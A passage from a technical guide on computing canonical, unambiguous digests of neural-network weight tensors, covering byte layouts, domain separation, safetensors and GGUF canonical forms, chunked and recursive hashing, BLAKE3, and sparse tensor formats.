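The letter é in a tensor's name can be a single character, which UTF-8 (the usual encoding for text) writes as C3 A9, or an e followed by a combining accent, written as 65 CC 81. The two look identical on screen, but PyTorch treats them as different names, so the hashing program should use the name's bytes without converting one form into the other.

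### Domain separation

Length prefixes prevent confusion between the fields of one tensor, but a hierarchical digest must also prevent confusion between levels. The toy model's digest is D = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ d₃), and the input to that last hash is 96 bytes long. An attacker can use those 96 bytes as the values of a tensor with 24 float32 elements. If the program hashes only values, this tensor's digest is also D, so software that looks up data by digest could receive the tensor in place of the model without the attacker having to break the hash function.

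Domain separation prevents this by giving each kind of input its own tag. If every serialised tensor starts with one tag and every list of digests starts with another, no string can be both. The tags should have the same length, or carry length prefixes, so that one tag can't be the beginning of another.

The functions that Kelsey and colleagues define accept a customization string for this purpose. Their example uses "key fingerprint" for one application and "email signature" for another, so the two produce unrelated digests even from the same data. A program for hashing models could use "tensor" and "model". The functions also take a function name, but NIST reserves that input for its own use.

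### A complete byte layout

The layout below applies these choices to a.weight. Every integer takes eight bytes in little-endian order.

| Field | Rule | Bytes for a.weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | The eight characters tensor01 | 74 65 6E 73 6F 72 30 31 |
| Dtype length | Number of bytes in the dtype label | 03 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| Dtype | The safetensors label, here F32 | 46 33 32 |
| Rank | Number of dimensions | 02 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
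| Shape | One integer per dimension | 02 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 03 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| Data length | Number of bytes of data | 18 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| Data | Elements in row-major, little-endian order | 00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40 00 00 40 40 00 00 80 40 00 00 A0 40 00 00 C0 40 |

The result is 75 bytes long, and its SHA-256 digest can serve as d₁. The serialised forms of a.bias and b.weight are 51 and 99 bytes long. The header takes up most of the space only because these tensors are so small. In a real model, it adds about 50 bytes to tensors of several megabytes.

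Different tensors can't share a serialisation, because a reader can recover the dtype, the shape and every element by reading the bytes from the left. The first eight bytes give the kind of object. The next eight give the length of the dtype label, so the reader knows where the label ends. The rank then gives the number of sizes that follow. The [3, 2] version of a.weight has the same data, but its two sizes are swapped.

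The rank also distinguishes a single number, which has rank 0 and no sizes, from a list of one number, which has rank 1 and size 1, even though their data is identical. Empty tensors with shapes [0, 3] and [3, 0] both have no data, so only their shapes distinguish them. For ordinary dtypes, the program can calculate the data length from the dtype and shape, but including the length gives the program a simple check and is useful for packed formats.

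The layout leaves out the tensor's name, which the program can add at the next level when it combines the tensor digests. That way, tied weights with two names need only one tensor digest. The name takes the same form as the dtype label, so a.weight is written as its length, 08 00 00 00 00 00 00 00, followed by its characters, 61 2E 77 65 69 67 68 74. If the developers later change any rule, they should change the tag to tensor02 so that nobody compares digests computed under different rules.

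### Deterministic CBOR and canonical JSON

Developers can also build on CBOR, a standard binary format for structured data. IETF's *RFC 8949* (2020) includes rules for encoding it deterministically. Integers and lengths must take their shortest form, and the keys of a map (a set of named values) must be in a fixed order. Floating-point numbers must also take the shortest form that preserves their value, so the encoding can lose a tensor's data type. All six elements of a.weight fit in 16 bits, so a list of them has the same encoding whether the tensor was float32, float16 or bfloat16.

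The standard also leaves some decisions to the application, such as whether to keep negative zero and how to write NaN. *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) argues that this flexibility makes it harder for general-purpose CBOR libraries to offer deterministic encoding as an option. A separate draft, *dCBOR* (McNally, 2025), narrows the choices further. Its rules turn a floating-point 2 into the integer 2 and −0 into 0. That suits applications that need only the numeric value, but a digest of weights should keep those differences.

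Typed arrays avoid most of these problems. IETF's *Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR) Tags for Typed Arrays* defines tags that state the number type and byte order of a whole block of raw bytes. The block can go inside another tag that gives the shape and specifies row-major order. For a.weight, the header is D8 28 82 82 02 03 D8 55 58 18, and the same 24 bytes of data follow, for a total of 34 bytes instead of 75. The standard has no tag for bfloat16, and it allows both byte orders, so a canonical encoding still needs a rule that fixes one.

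JSON, a text format for structured data, allows many spellings of the same content. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) fixes a single spelling by removing optional spaces, sorting the keys and writing each number in one way. The scheme treats numbers as 64-bit floats, so an integer above 2⁵³ may lose its last digits unless the program writes it as a string. It rejects NaN and infinity, and it writes −0 as 0. It also wastes space on weights, since the float32 number closest to 0.1 becomes 0.10000000149011612, which takes 19 bytes instead of 4.

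Canonical JSON works well for a tensor's description, such as {"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3]}. A program can prefix this description with its length and then append the raw data. Rundgren and colleagues' scheme leaves accented characters unchanged, which is also the right choice for tensor names.

### Which choices safetensors fixes

According to Hugging Face, the safetensors format always stores tensor data in little-endian, row-major order without gaps between elements. A program can therefore copy each tensor's bytes directly into the layout above and read the dtype and shape from the file's header.

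The file as a whole has no canonical form. Two programs can save the same tensors as different bytes if they list the tensors in a different order or if one adds spaces at the end of the header. The format also doesn't restrict the values, so a file may contain NaN or infinity.

Some of the format's rules exist for security. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that an attacker could append arbitrary data to a safetensors file without making it invalid, so the same file could also be valid in another format. A digest of the tensors would have stayed the same, because the extra data belonged to none of them. The current rules prevent this by requiring the tensors to account for every byte after the header.

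Duplicate names could also mislead a check. If a header contains two entries called a.weight that refer to different data, the hashing program might use the first and the loader the second. The digest would then match even though the model runs on weights that nobody checked. Hugging Face disallows duplicates but warns that some other parsers may accept them, so a hashing program should reject such a file itself.

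### A canonical form for GGUF

GGUF files leave more choices open. Debian's copy of the specification allows both byte orders but, when it was written, there was no way to tell from a file which one it used. Each tensor must start at a multiple of the file's alignment, which is 32 bytes by default, with zeros filling the gaps. If the toy model's tensors are in their usual order, a.bias starts 32 bytes into the data by default and 64 bytes in with an alignment of 64. llama.cpp's software also writes the dimensions in reverse order, so a PyTorch tensor of shape [2, 3] appears in the file as [3, 2]. A program that compares digests across the two formats has to reverse them again.

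The GGUF specification defines no canonical form, as the developers of the uor-addr library note in UOR Foundation's *uor_addr/gguf/mod.rs*. They define one themselves. The library builds a short summary of the file, which they call a skeleton, and hashes that. UOR Foundation's *Module value* gives its contents in order:

1. A fixed header of 32 bytes, with the format's identifying number, its version, the number of tensors, the number of metadata entries and the alignment.
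2. The metadata entries, sorted by key, with a SHA-256 digest in place of each string or array.
3. An entry for each tensor, sorted by name, with the digest of the name, the number of dimensions, the sizes, the type number, a recalculated position and the digest of the data.

A tensor with two dimensions takes 96 bytes in the skeleton, however large it is. The toy model's skeleton would take 312 bytes plus its metadata. The names need no length prefixes because their digests are always 32 bytes long.

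The library calculates each tensor's position from the sorted order and ignores its position in the original file, so rearranging the tensors or the metadata entries does not change the digest. Relabelling a float16 tensor as bfloat16 changes the digest because the skeleton includes the type number. llama.cpp's gguf-hash would not detect this change. The skeleton also includes the metadata, so correcting the model's description changes the digest too.

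Users can choose another function, such as SHA-512 or BLAKE3, for the final hash. The digests inside the skeleton always use SHA-256, so choosing SHA-512 does not protect against someone who can find collisions in SHA-256. UOR Foundation is now on version 2 of the form, which gives different digests from version 1, so anyone publishing a digest should state which version produced it.

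## Hashing a dense array: in one pass, in chunks or dimension by dimension

The serialised form of a.weight is only 75 bytes, but a real weight matrix can fill hundreds of megabytes, so it matters how a program divides the work of hashing it. The program can hash all the bytes in one pass, hash fixed-size chunks and then hash their digests, or work dimension by dimension, computing the digest of a matrix from the digests of its rows. These methods give different digests for the same tensor, so the publisher and the user have to agree on one.

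In the pseudocode below, data(T) is the data of tensor T in the byte layout above, and header(T) is everything before that data. int(n) is the number n as an eight-byte little-endian integer. Each word in quotation marks is an eight-character tag.

### One pass

```
one_pass(T):
    return H(header(T) ‖ data(T))
```

The program can read the data a little at a time, so it needs almost no memory, but it can't share the work among processor cores. SHA-256 divides its input into 64-byte blocks and uses a compression function to mix each one into a 32-byte running value. Each compression step needs the running value from the step before, so the steps have to run in order.

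### Fixed-size chunks

```
chunked(T, C):
    head ← header(T)
    split data(T) into m chunks of C bytes (the last may be shorter)
    for k = 0 to m−1, in parallel:
        h[k] ← H("chunk001" ‖ chunk[k])
    return H("chunks01" ‖ head ‖ int(C) ‖ h[0] ‖ … ‖ h[m−1])
```

Chunks of 8 bytes split a.weight into three parts: (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Changing the 4 changes the digest of the middle chunk and the final digest. Anyone who kept the three chunk digests can see that the change is in the 3 or the 4, which are in different rows.

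Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use a simpler version that they call map-reduce hashing. It is part of AFTUNE, their system for auditing a cloud provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer. The program flattens a tensor X with n elements into one long row and cuts it into m = ⌈n/C⌉ chunks of C elements. Each GPU thread hashes one chunk, and the CPU then hashes the joined digests:

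hₖ = H(chunkₖ) for k = 0, …, m − 1

D(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁)

The default hash function is BLAKE3, and the chunk size ranges from 1,024 to 4,096 depending on the model. For a 4096 by 4096 bfloat16 matrix and chunks of 4,096 elements, the GPU hashes 32 MiB and leaves only 128 KiB of digests for the CPU. (Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi built, also hashes blocks on the GPU, but it combines their digests there too, using a Merkle tree.)

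In tests on four models, AFTUNE lengthened training by 11% to 83%. At the lightest setting, fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-14B on 2,048 samples took 128.1 seconds instead of 114.9. The 83% was for an image model, DINOv2-Giant, at the setting with the most frequent hashing. These figures include saving data to storage and other bookkeeping, but hashing usually accounted for most of the extra time, because it occupies the GPU and training has to wait for it. The overhead also depends on how much data there is to hash. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 21% with the optimiser SGD to 33% with AdamW, which keeps two extra numbers for every weight. The tests compared AFTUNE with training without hashing, so they don't measure how much time the chunks save over a single pass.

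The map-reduce formula has no header, so the digest does not cover the tensor's shape or dtype. This matters less in AFTUNE because the auditor also reruns part of the training on the stored tensors, and tensors with the wrong dimensions would not fit. The formula also has no tags, so a chunk could be mistaken for a whole tensor. A program that relies on the digest alone should include both a header and tags.

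### Recursion along the dimensions

A recursive procedure treats an array as a list of slices, hashes each slice the same way, and then hashes the list of results. X[i] is the slice of array X whose first index is i, so a.weight[0] is the row (1, 2, 3). The parameter b sets where the recursion stops, which is at single numbers (scalars) if b is 0 and at rows if b is 1.

```
nested(T, b):
    head ← header(T)
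    return H("nested01" ‖ head ‖ R(T, b))

R(X, b):
    if X has b dimensions or fewer:              # base case
        return H("leaf0001" ‖ int(bytes in data(X)) ‖ data(X))
    n ← size of the first dimension of X
    return H("node0001" ‖ int(n) ‖ R(X[0], b) ‖ … ‖ R(X[n−1], b))
```

For a.weight, recursion to scalars takes ten hashes:

| Part | Input to H | Input size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
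| Each of the six elements | "leaf0001", the length 4, the element's bytes | 20 bytes | s₁ to s₆ |
| First row | "node0001", the count 3, s₁ ‖ s₂ ‖ s₃ | 112 bytes | r₁ |
| Second row | "node0001", the count 3, s₄ ‖ s₅ ‖ s₆ | 112 bytes | r₂ |
| Matrix | "node0001", the count 2, r₁ ‖ r₂ | 80 bytes | R |
| Whole tensor | "nested01", the 51-byte header, R | 91 bytes | Digest |

If the recursion stops at rows, each row is a leaf. The 28-byte input for the first row consists of "leaf0001", the length 12 and the 12 bytes that represent 1, 2 and 3. The matrix and the whole tensor are hashed as before, for a total of four hashes. Both versions detect a change to any element, but r₁ is now a hash of three numbers instead of three digests. The final digests are therefore unrelated, so the hashing rule has to specify b.

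The tags and lengths distinguish the two versions. Without them, the joined scalar digests of one row could be mistaken for the data of a longer row. The header would reveal the difference in a check of the whole tensor, but not in a check of one row.

*BLAKE3* (O'Connor, Aumasson and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions for hashing safely in a tree. No complete tree may be part of another, the shape of the tree must be unambiguous, and the inputs to the hash function must contain the whole message. The procedure above meets these conditions because "nested01" appears only at the top, the other tags and the counts fix the shape, and the leaves contain every byte of data. Anyone who found two different tensors with the same digest would therefore also have found a collision in H.

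A program must also recurse over the dimensions in a fixed order. Recursing over the columns of a.weight would give the slices (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and so a different digest. If a program sometimes starts with columns, it can also give two different square matrices the same digest. For example, hashing p.weight by columns and q.weight by rows gives the same digest, because each matrix is the transpose of the other. This could happen if the program follows whichever order is faster in memory. It should always start with the first dimension in the tensor's shape.

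The blockchain Ethereum uses a similar recursion. Under its *simple serialize* rules, a program packs neighbouring numbers into 32-byte pieces, fills any gap with zeros and hashes the pieces together in pairs. A row that fits into one piece needs no hash, since the padded piece serves as its digest. The format has no floating-point type, but a program could treat each float32 number as an integer with the same bits. The rows (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 3, 0) would then have the same digest. Ethereum's software can tell them apart because it already has the type of each object, including the length of a fixed-size row. For a weight tensor, the header has to supply that information.

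### Counting the compression steps

The number of compression steps measures how much computation each method needs on any computer. As NIST defines it, SHA-256 pads every input with a 1 bit, enough zeros to fill the last 64-byte block, and the input's length as a 64-bit number. This adds at least 9 bytes, so an input of L bytes takes ⌈(L + 9)/64⌉ steps. A single 4-byte float32 number takes a full step, and an input that exactly fills its blocks takes one extra step for the padding.

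A 4096 by 4096 float32 matrix has 16,777,216 elements and 67,108,864 bytes of data. Without tags, lengths and headers, the counts are:

```
One pass
    67,108,864 / 64 + 1                          =  1,048,577

Recursion to scalars
    elements:  16,777,216 × 1                    = 16,777,216
    rows:      4,096 × (4,096 × 32 / 64 + 1)     =  8,392,704
    matrix:    4,096 × 32 / 64 + 1               =      2,049
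    total                                        = 25,171,969

Recursion to rows
    rows:      4,096 × (4,096 × 4 / 64 + 1)      =  1,052,672
    matrix:    4,096 × 32 / 64 + 1               =      2,049
    total                                        =  1,054,721
```

Recursion to scalars takes 24 times as many steps as one pass. Hashing the leaves takes 16 times as many, because each 4-byte element uses a whole 64-byte block. Hashing the resulting digests takes another 8 times as many, because each 4-byte element has been replaced by a 32-byte digest. Recursion to rows adds only 6,144 steps, or 0.6%.

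Leaving out the tags, lengths and headers lowers each total by no more than two steps, because they mostly fit into space that the padding would otherwise fill with zeros.

The table adds the method with 1 MiB chunks. The longest chain is the number of steps that must run one after another even with unlimited cores. The last column shows how much space the digests of the chunks, rows or elements take up if someone keeps them to trace a change.

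| Method | Steps | Compared with one pass | Longest chain | Digests to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1,048,577 | – | 1,048,577 | None |
| 1 MiB chunks | 1,048,673 | 0.01% more | 16,418 | 2 KiB |
| Recursion to rows | 1,054,721 | 0.6% more | 2,306 | 128 KiB |
| Recursion to scalars | 25,171,969 | 24 times as many | 4,099 | 512 MiB |

Measurements on tables of data show a similar slowdown from hashing each value separately. In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, Ali and Cassioli (2026) compared a tree with one leaf per cell to a tree with one leaf per line of the file. For tables of 50 rows, the cell-based tree took 4.1 times as long to build with 3 columns, 10 times as long with 10 and 29.7 times as long with 30. These ratios are close to the number of cells in each line, which suggests that the time depended mainly on the number of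 hash calls and much less on the number of bytes hashed.

### What the extra digests make possible

Splitting a tensor into chunks or rows lets a program hash many parts at once. Splitting rows further into scalars does not help. It makes the longest chain of sequential steps longer, because each row's hash has to take in 128 KiB of digests instead of 16 KiB of numbers.

A row is often the most useful unit for tracing a change. In an ordinary PyTorch layer, each row of the weight matrix produces one of the layer's outputs. In a language model's embedding matrix, each row represents one token, which is a word or part of a word. A mismatch in one row therefore identifies the output or token whose weights changed, while a mismatch in a 1 MiB chunk of the example matrix only narrows the change to 64 rows. PyTorch's hash_tensor can give a separate value for each row, but it ignores the order of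 the numbers within the row.

Scalar digests would identify the exact element, but at 512 MiB they take eight times as much space as the matrix. Anyone with that much space could keep a copy of the matrix and compare the numbers directly. Publishing scalar digests would also reveal the weights, because a bfloat16 number has only 65,536 possible bit patterns, so anyone could hash them all and look up each digest.

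Chunking should restart at the beginning of each tensor. Ali and Cassioli also tested splitting a whole model file into 1 MB chunks without regard to where each tensor began. In a 1.94 MB model with 80 tensors, a mismatch in one chunk left an average of 40.5 tensors that might have changed.

Hashing by rows lets a user check part of a tensor. With the header and the list of row digests, the user can recompute the final digest to confirm that the list is genuine, and then check any one row without the other 4,095. (A Merkle tree over the rows would reduce the number of digests needed.) Chunks can be checked the same way, but their boundaries may not line up with the part that the user has. Rows have a similar limitation when software divides a matrix among several GPUs by columns, because no GPU then has a complete row to hash.

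Hashing by row also makes it easier to recognise an insertion or deletion. Suppose a developer removes one token from a model's vocabulary, which deletes one row of the embedding matrix and moves every later row up by one. In Ali and Cassioli's scheme, each leaf includes its row number, so deleting one row from a 20-row table caused mismatches in 11 to 15 rows, depending on the column. The recursive procedure above leaves row numbers out, so the later digests stay the same but move up the list, and a program can find the missing row by aligning the old and new lists. Changing the order of the rows still changes the final digest, because the program hashes the row digests in order. With fixed-size chunks, every chunk after the deletion would normally change, unless the missing row filled a whole number of chunks.

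The chunked digest also depends on the chunk size. If a publisher moves from 1 MiB to 4 MiB chunks to suit new hardware, every reference digest changes even though the weights have not. Hashing in one pass or recursing down to rows avoids this, because the tensor's shape alone determines how the data is split.

### Very short and very long rows

Recursing down to rows adds little hashing for the example matrix because each row holds 16 KiB. Every leaf adds a 64-byte padding block and a 32-byte digest that the next level has to hash, about 96 bytes in total. For leaves of L bytes, where L is a multiple of 64, the overhead is therefore about 96/L, which is 0.6% for 16 KiB and 9.4% for 1 KiB.

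Convolutional networks often have much shorter rows. In a float32 convolutional weight tensor of shape [512, 512, 3, 3], each row along the last dimension has only three numbers, or 12 bytes. Hashing the tensor in one pass takes 147,457 steps, while recursing to rows takes 1,442,561, almost ten times as many. Stopping at the 512 slices of shape [512, 3, 3], each 18 KiB, takes 148,225 steps, only 0.5% more than one pass. Each slice produces one output channel, so it is also a sensible unit for tracing a change.

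The program can use a simple rule to decide where to stop, such as recursing only while the next slices would hold at least 4 KiB. The rule should depend only on the dtype and shape, so that everyone stops at the same level. A minimum size would also prevent recursion to scalars in packed 4-bit tensors, where two numbers share a byte and so neither has its own byte to hash.

Very long rows cause the opposite problem. A one-dimensional tensor is a single row, and some training software joins all the weights of a layer into one such tensor. With a billion float32 numbers, it takes up 4 GB. Hashing it as one leaf takes 62.5 million sequential steps, and a mismatch doesn't show where the change is. A program can avoid this by using the chunked method for any leaf above a fixed limit, such as 1 MiB.

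### ParallelHash and BLAKE3

Developers can use ParallelHash instead of designing their own chunked hash. Kelsey and colleagues define it in the same NIST publication as TupleHash. It divides its input into blocks of B bytes, hashes each one separately, then hashes the resulting digests together with B, the number of blocks and the requested output length. With B = 32, the 75-byte serialisation of a.weight splits into blocks of 32, 32 and 11 bytes. Only the final hash includes the function name "ParallelHash", which separates it from the block hashes.

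A computer that can hash 4 blocks at once gets the same digest as one that can hash 32. But changing B gives an unrelated digest, so the publisher has to state its value. Like TupleHash, ParallelHash can't produce a SHA-256 digest.

BLAKE3 fixes the chunk size at 1,024 bytes, so users don't have to choose one. It combines the chunks' 32-byte results in pairs, in a binary tree, until one remains. O'Connor and colleagues chose small chunks so that even inputs of a few kilobytes could benefit from parallel hashing. In their measurements, this size still gave at least 90% of the peak speed possible with much larger chunks. BLAKE3 is not a NIST standard, and IETF's *The BLAKE3 Hashing Framework* (2024) is a draft specification, but the function is already widely used. The compiler project LLVM, for example, includes a copy in its source code.

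The example matrix's data fills 65,536 BLAKE3 chunks. Hashing each chunk takes 16 compression steps, and combining the results takes another 65,535, for a total of 1,114,111. The longest chain of dependent steps is only 32, with 16 within a chunk and 16 up the tree. A program that keeps the intermediate results can also update the digest in 32 steps after an edit to one chunk.

BLAKE3 includes each chunk's number in its calculation, so identical chunks at different positions give different results. O'Connor and colleagues did this partly to stop programmers from hashing an all-zero chunk once and reusing the result, because the time saved could reveal something about secret data. Published weights aren't secret, so this concern doesn't apply to them, and the recursive procedure above lets a program reuse the digest of an all-zero row.

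BLAKE3's chunks line up with the rows of a matrix only if the data starts on a chunk boundary. Putting the 51-byte header first shifts the rows, so a 16 KiB row spans 17 chunks instead of 16. A program can avoid this by hashing the data alone with BLAKE3, then hashing the header together with the resulting digest. Ordinary BLAKE3 libraries return only the final digest, so checking individual chunks also requires a tool such as Bao, which works with the rest of the hash tree.

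## Hashing a sparse tensor

Ten of the twelve numbers in b.weight are zeros. A sparse tensor stores the positions and values of selected elements in arrays, and all other elements are treated as zero. This saves space when nearly all the elements are zero, as in a heavily pruned model. But many different sets of arrays can represent the same matrix, so hashing the arrays as stored can produce several digests for it.

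### Coordinate, compressed-row and block formats

| Format | Arrays for b.weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | All 12 numbers | 48 bytes |
| COO | Row numbers 0, 2; column numbers 1, 3; values 5, 7 | 16 + 16 + 8 = 40 bytes |
| CSR, 64-bit indices | Row totals 0, 1, 1, 2; column numbers 1, 3; values 5, 7 | 32 + 16 + 8 = 56 bytes |
| CSR, 32-bit indices | The same numbers | 16 + 8 + 8 = 32 bytes |
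| BSR, 1 × 2 blocks, 64-bit indices | Row totals 0, 1, 1, 2; block columns 0, 1; blocks (0, 5), (0, 7) | 32 + 16 + 16 = 64 bytes |

The coordinate format (COO) records the full position of each stored element. PyTorch's *torch.sparse* stores these positions as 64-bit integers in one array, with all the row numbers before the column numbers.

Compressed sparse row (CSR) replaces the row numbers with running totals of the elements, so the difference between neighbouring totals is the number of elements in each row. For b.weight, the rows have one, none and one. Block sparse row (BSR) applies the same idea to rectangular blocks and stores every selected block in full, including any zeros. CSC and BSC are the equivalent formats for columns.

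The savings appear in larger matrices. In PyTorch's example, a 10,000 by 10,000 float32 matrix with 100,000 non-zero elements takes 400 MB in dense form, 2 MB in COO and 1.28 MB in CSR. Each COO entry in this matrix takes 20 bytes and each dense element takes 4, so COO saves space only if fewer than a fifth of the elements are non-zero. For CSR with 64-bit indices, the limit is about a third.

### Semi-structured 2:4 sparsity

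Developers who prune half of a model's weights can use the 2:4 format instead, which some NVIDIA GPUs can process faster than a dense matrix. It keeps two elements from every group of four and records each one's position in the group with 2 bits. In float16 or bfloat16, the result is 9/16 the size of the dense matrix.

PyTorch requires both dimensions to be multiples of 64 for these dtypes, so b.weight is too small, but a bfloat16 copy still illustrates the problem for hashing. Each row is one group of four, and the format keeps two elements from each group. From the first row, (0, 5, 0, 0), it keeps the 5 and any one of the three zeros. The last row also allows three choices, and the middle row, all zeros, allows six. The same matrix therefore has 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 possible 2:4 forms, even if the kept elements stay in order.

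The simplest approach for this format is to restore the zeros and hash the dense tensor. This less than doubles the number of bytes to hash, and the digest no longer depends on which zeros the format omitted.

### Why the stored arrays are a poor input

COO leaves more choices open. All of these entries describe b.weight:

| Stored entries | Difference |
|---|---|
| [0, 1] = 5, [2, 3] = 7 | None |
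| [2, 3] = 7, [0, 1] = 5 | Another order |
| [0, 1] = 2, [0, 1] = 3, [2, 3] = 7 | A repeated position |
| [0, 1] = 5, [1, 0] = 0, [2, 3] = 7 | A stored zero |

PyTorch allows repeated positions because it defines the element as the sum of all the values stored there. Ordinary addition can produce them, since PyTorch adds two sparse COO tensors by joining their lists of entries, and any position in both lists then appears twice.

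PyTorch's coalesce() function adds up values stored at the same position and sorts the entries. PyTorch guarantees that the positions in a coalesced tensor are unique and in lexicographical order, which for a matrix means by row and then by column. It does not guarantee that the tensor stores no zeros, and the addition can create one, for example from 5 and −5 at the same position.

The Python library SciPy also treats removing zeros as a separate step. An example in its documentation adds a stored zero to a sparse array with five non-zero elements. The array then has six stored elements, but its dense form is unchanged. Calling eliminate_zeros() brings the number back to five.

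The arrays can still differ in index width after a program has merged duplicates, sorted the entries and removed zeros. PyTorch accepts 32-bit or 64-bit indices for CSR, and recommends 32-bit indices with Intel's MKL math library. According to SciPy's *Migration from spmatrix to sparray*, the newer sparse arrays keep the index width of the compressed data they receive, while the older sparse matrices may reduce it to 32 bits. Moving to the newer interface could therefore change a digest of the arrays without changing the matrix.

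"Canonical" also means different things in different libraries. Apache Arrow, a format for exchanging data between programs, sorts COO entries by row and then by column, while SciPy sorts them by column first, according to Arrow's documentation. The two libraries would put entries at [0, 3] and [2, 1] in opposite orders, so a hashing rule has to specify the order instead of relying on a library's "canonical" flag.

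### A canonical procedure

The procedure below uses the notation and byte layout of the dense methods, but with its own tag.

```
sparse(T):
    E ← stored (position, value) pairs of T
    reject T if any position lies outside its shape
    merge pairs that have the same position
    remove every pair whose value is +0
    sort E by position, first dimension first
    return H("sparse01" ‖ int(bytes in dtype label) ‖ dtype label
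             ‖ int(rank) ‖ int(each size in the shape)
             ‖ int(number of pairs)
             ‖ int(each index of each position)
             ‖ values in the same order, little-endian)
```

For b.weight, the tag, dtype, rank, shape and count take 51 bytes. The indices 0, 1, 2, 3 take 32 bytes and the values 5 and 7 take 8, for a total of 91. Every set of entries in the table above gives this same input. So does the CSR form, once the program converts its running totals back to row numbers.

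The program checks the positions itself because PyTorch leaves its own consistency checks for sparse tensors off by default.

If the hash left out the shape, b.weight would have the same digest as a [3, 5] matrix with the same two entries and an extra column of zeros, even though that matrix takes five inputs instead of four. The shape is easy to omit because PyTorch and SciPy can both construct a CSR matrix without it. They infer the number of columns from the largest column index, so the [3, 5] matrix would load as [3, 4].

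Leaving out the count as well makes the hash input more ambiguous. In an int64 copy of b.weight, the indices and values together are the integers 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7. These integers also describe a one-dimensional tensor with 3, 5 and 7 at positions 0, 1 and 2. If the shape is present and nothing follows the tensor, the total length determines the count. The count is necessary when a program feeds several tensors into one running hash, because nothing else marks where the indices end and the values begin.

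### Adding repeated values

The merging step is risky because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order. Suppose an attacker replaces the 5 at [0, 1] with three entries at that position: 10³⁰, 5 and −10³⁰. Adding them from left to right in float32 gives 0, because 5 is too small to change 10³⁰. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 5.

A hashing rule can avoid depending on the order of the entries by calculating their exact sum and rounding it once. But the model might still add them from left to right, in which case the digest would match the original even though the model ran with 0 in place of 5.

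It is safer for the publisher to merge repeated entries before saving the model and computing the reference digest. The program that checks the model can then reject any tensor with repeated positions instead of merging them.

### Stored zeros and negative zeros

The procedure removes only +0, since a missing element stands for +0 and the strict definition of equality treats −0 as different. However, PyTorch also drops −0 when it converts a dense tensor to CSR, so a pruned tensor may lose its negative zeros. A publisher who wants the dense and sparse copies to have the same digest should replace every −0 with +0 before computing the reference.

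Removing stored zeros is a reasonable rule for weights that the model uses only in matrix multiplication. Other operations may treat a stored zero differently from a missing element. PyTorch's sparse softmax, which turns a row of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, treats missing elements as minus infinity. If the first row of b.weight stores only the 5, the result is a single proportion of 1. If the row also stores a zero at [0, 0], the proportions are about 0.007 and 0.993. SciPy's graph functions also distinguish a link of weight zero from a missing link. If a model depends on this difference, its digest needs to include the stored zeros.

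### Identifying the representation or the values

A digest of a sparse tensor can follow one of two policies. Under a representation policy, the digest identifies the tensor in its sparse form. The strictest version hashes every array exactly as stored, with labels for the format, index width and any block size. It needs no sorting and detects every change to the arrays, but its digest also changes after a harmless conversion from COO to CSR. The canonical procedure instead ignores the format, the order of the entries and stored zeros. Its digest still differs from the digest of a dense copy, which has a different tag and layout.

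Under a value policy, dense and sparse copies of a tensor have the same digest. If a publisher distributes a pruned model in sparse form and a user's software expands it on loading, the user could still check the tensors in memory against the publisher's reference digests.

Matching digests under a value policy show that the dense and sparse copies have the same weights, but software may still handle the copies differently in unusual cases. For example, if an input is infinite, dense software multiplies it by zero and gets NaN, while sparse software usually skips zeros that aren't stored and avoids the NaN.

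### Hashing the dense form as a stream

A program can compute the dense digest of a sparse tensor without building the dense tensor in memory. Most hash libraries accept their input in pieces. IETF's draft for BLAKE3, for example, describes an "init" call, any number of "update" calls and a "finalize" call that returns the digest. The program goes through the sorted entries and supplies the missing zeros as it reaches them:

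```
dense_stream(T):
    start H with header(T)          # the header of the dense form
    next ← 0
    for each stored element, in row-major order:
        p ← its position in the flattened tensor
        feed (p − next) zeros, then the element's value
        next ← p + 1
    feed zeros for the remaining positions
    return the digest
```

In b.weight, the 5 is at position 1 of the flattened tensor and the 7 at position 11. The program feeds the hash function the header, one zero, the 5, nine zeros and the 7. These are the same 99 bytes as in the dense serialisation, so the digest is the same.

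The program needs only a small buffer of zeros, but it has to hash every zero in the tensor. For PyTorch's 10,000 by 10,000 example, this takes about 6.25 million SHA-256 compression steps, compared with about 31,000 for the canonical sparse procedure.

BLAKE3 includes each chunk's number when hashing it, so a program can't hash one all-zero chunk and reuse the result for the others. The program could instead compute a table of results for an all-zero chunk at every position and reuse the table for many tensors. For 400 MB of data, the table would take 12.5 MB. The program would need access to BLAKE3's internal tree to use it.

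### Sparse Merkle trees

A sparse Merkle tree avoids most of this work by giving empty regions of the same size the same digest. *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* (Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters, 2016) describes a tree with a leaf for every possible output of a hash function. For SHA-256, that means 2²⁵⁶ leaves, far too many to store. But nearly all of them are empty, and all empty leaves have the same hash, as do all nodes at the same level with only empty leaves below them (pylls, *gosmt*). A program can therefore calculate one default digest per level in advance and use it for every empty region at that level.

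A tensor needs a much smaller tree, with one leaf for each fixed-size piece of its dense data. With two numbers per leaf, b.weight fills six leaves, and two more empty ones bring the total to eight so that the tree is complete. Let N(x, y) = H("smtnode1" ‖ x ‖ y). The defaults for an empty leaf and an empty pair of leaves are:

E₀ = H("smtleaf1" ‖ 8 zero bytes)

E₁ = N(E₀, E₀)

Only the first leaf, (0, 5), and the sixth, (0, 7), contain a non-zero number. If A and B are their digests, the root is:

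R = N(N(N(A, E₀), E₁), N(N(E₀, B), E₁))

With E₀ and E₁ already known, this takes 7 hashes instead of 15. A last hash, H("smtroot1" ‖ header(T) ‖ R), adds the dtype and shape.

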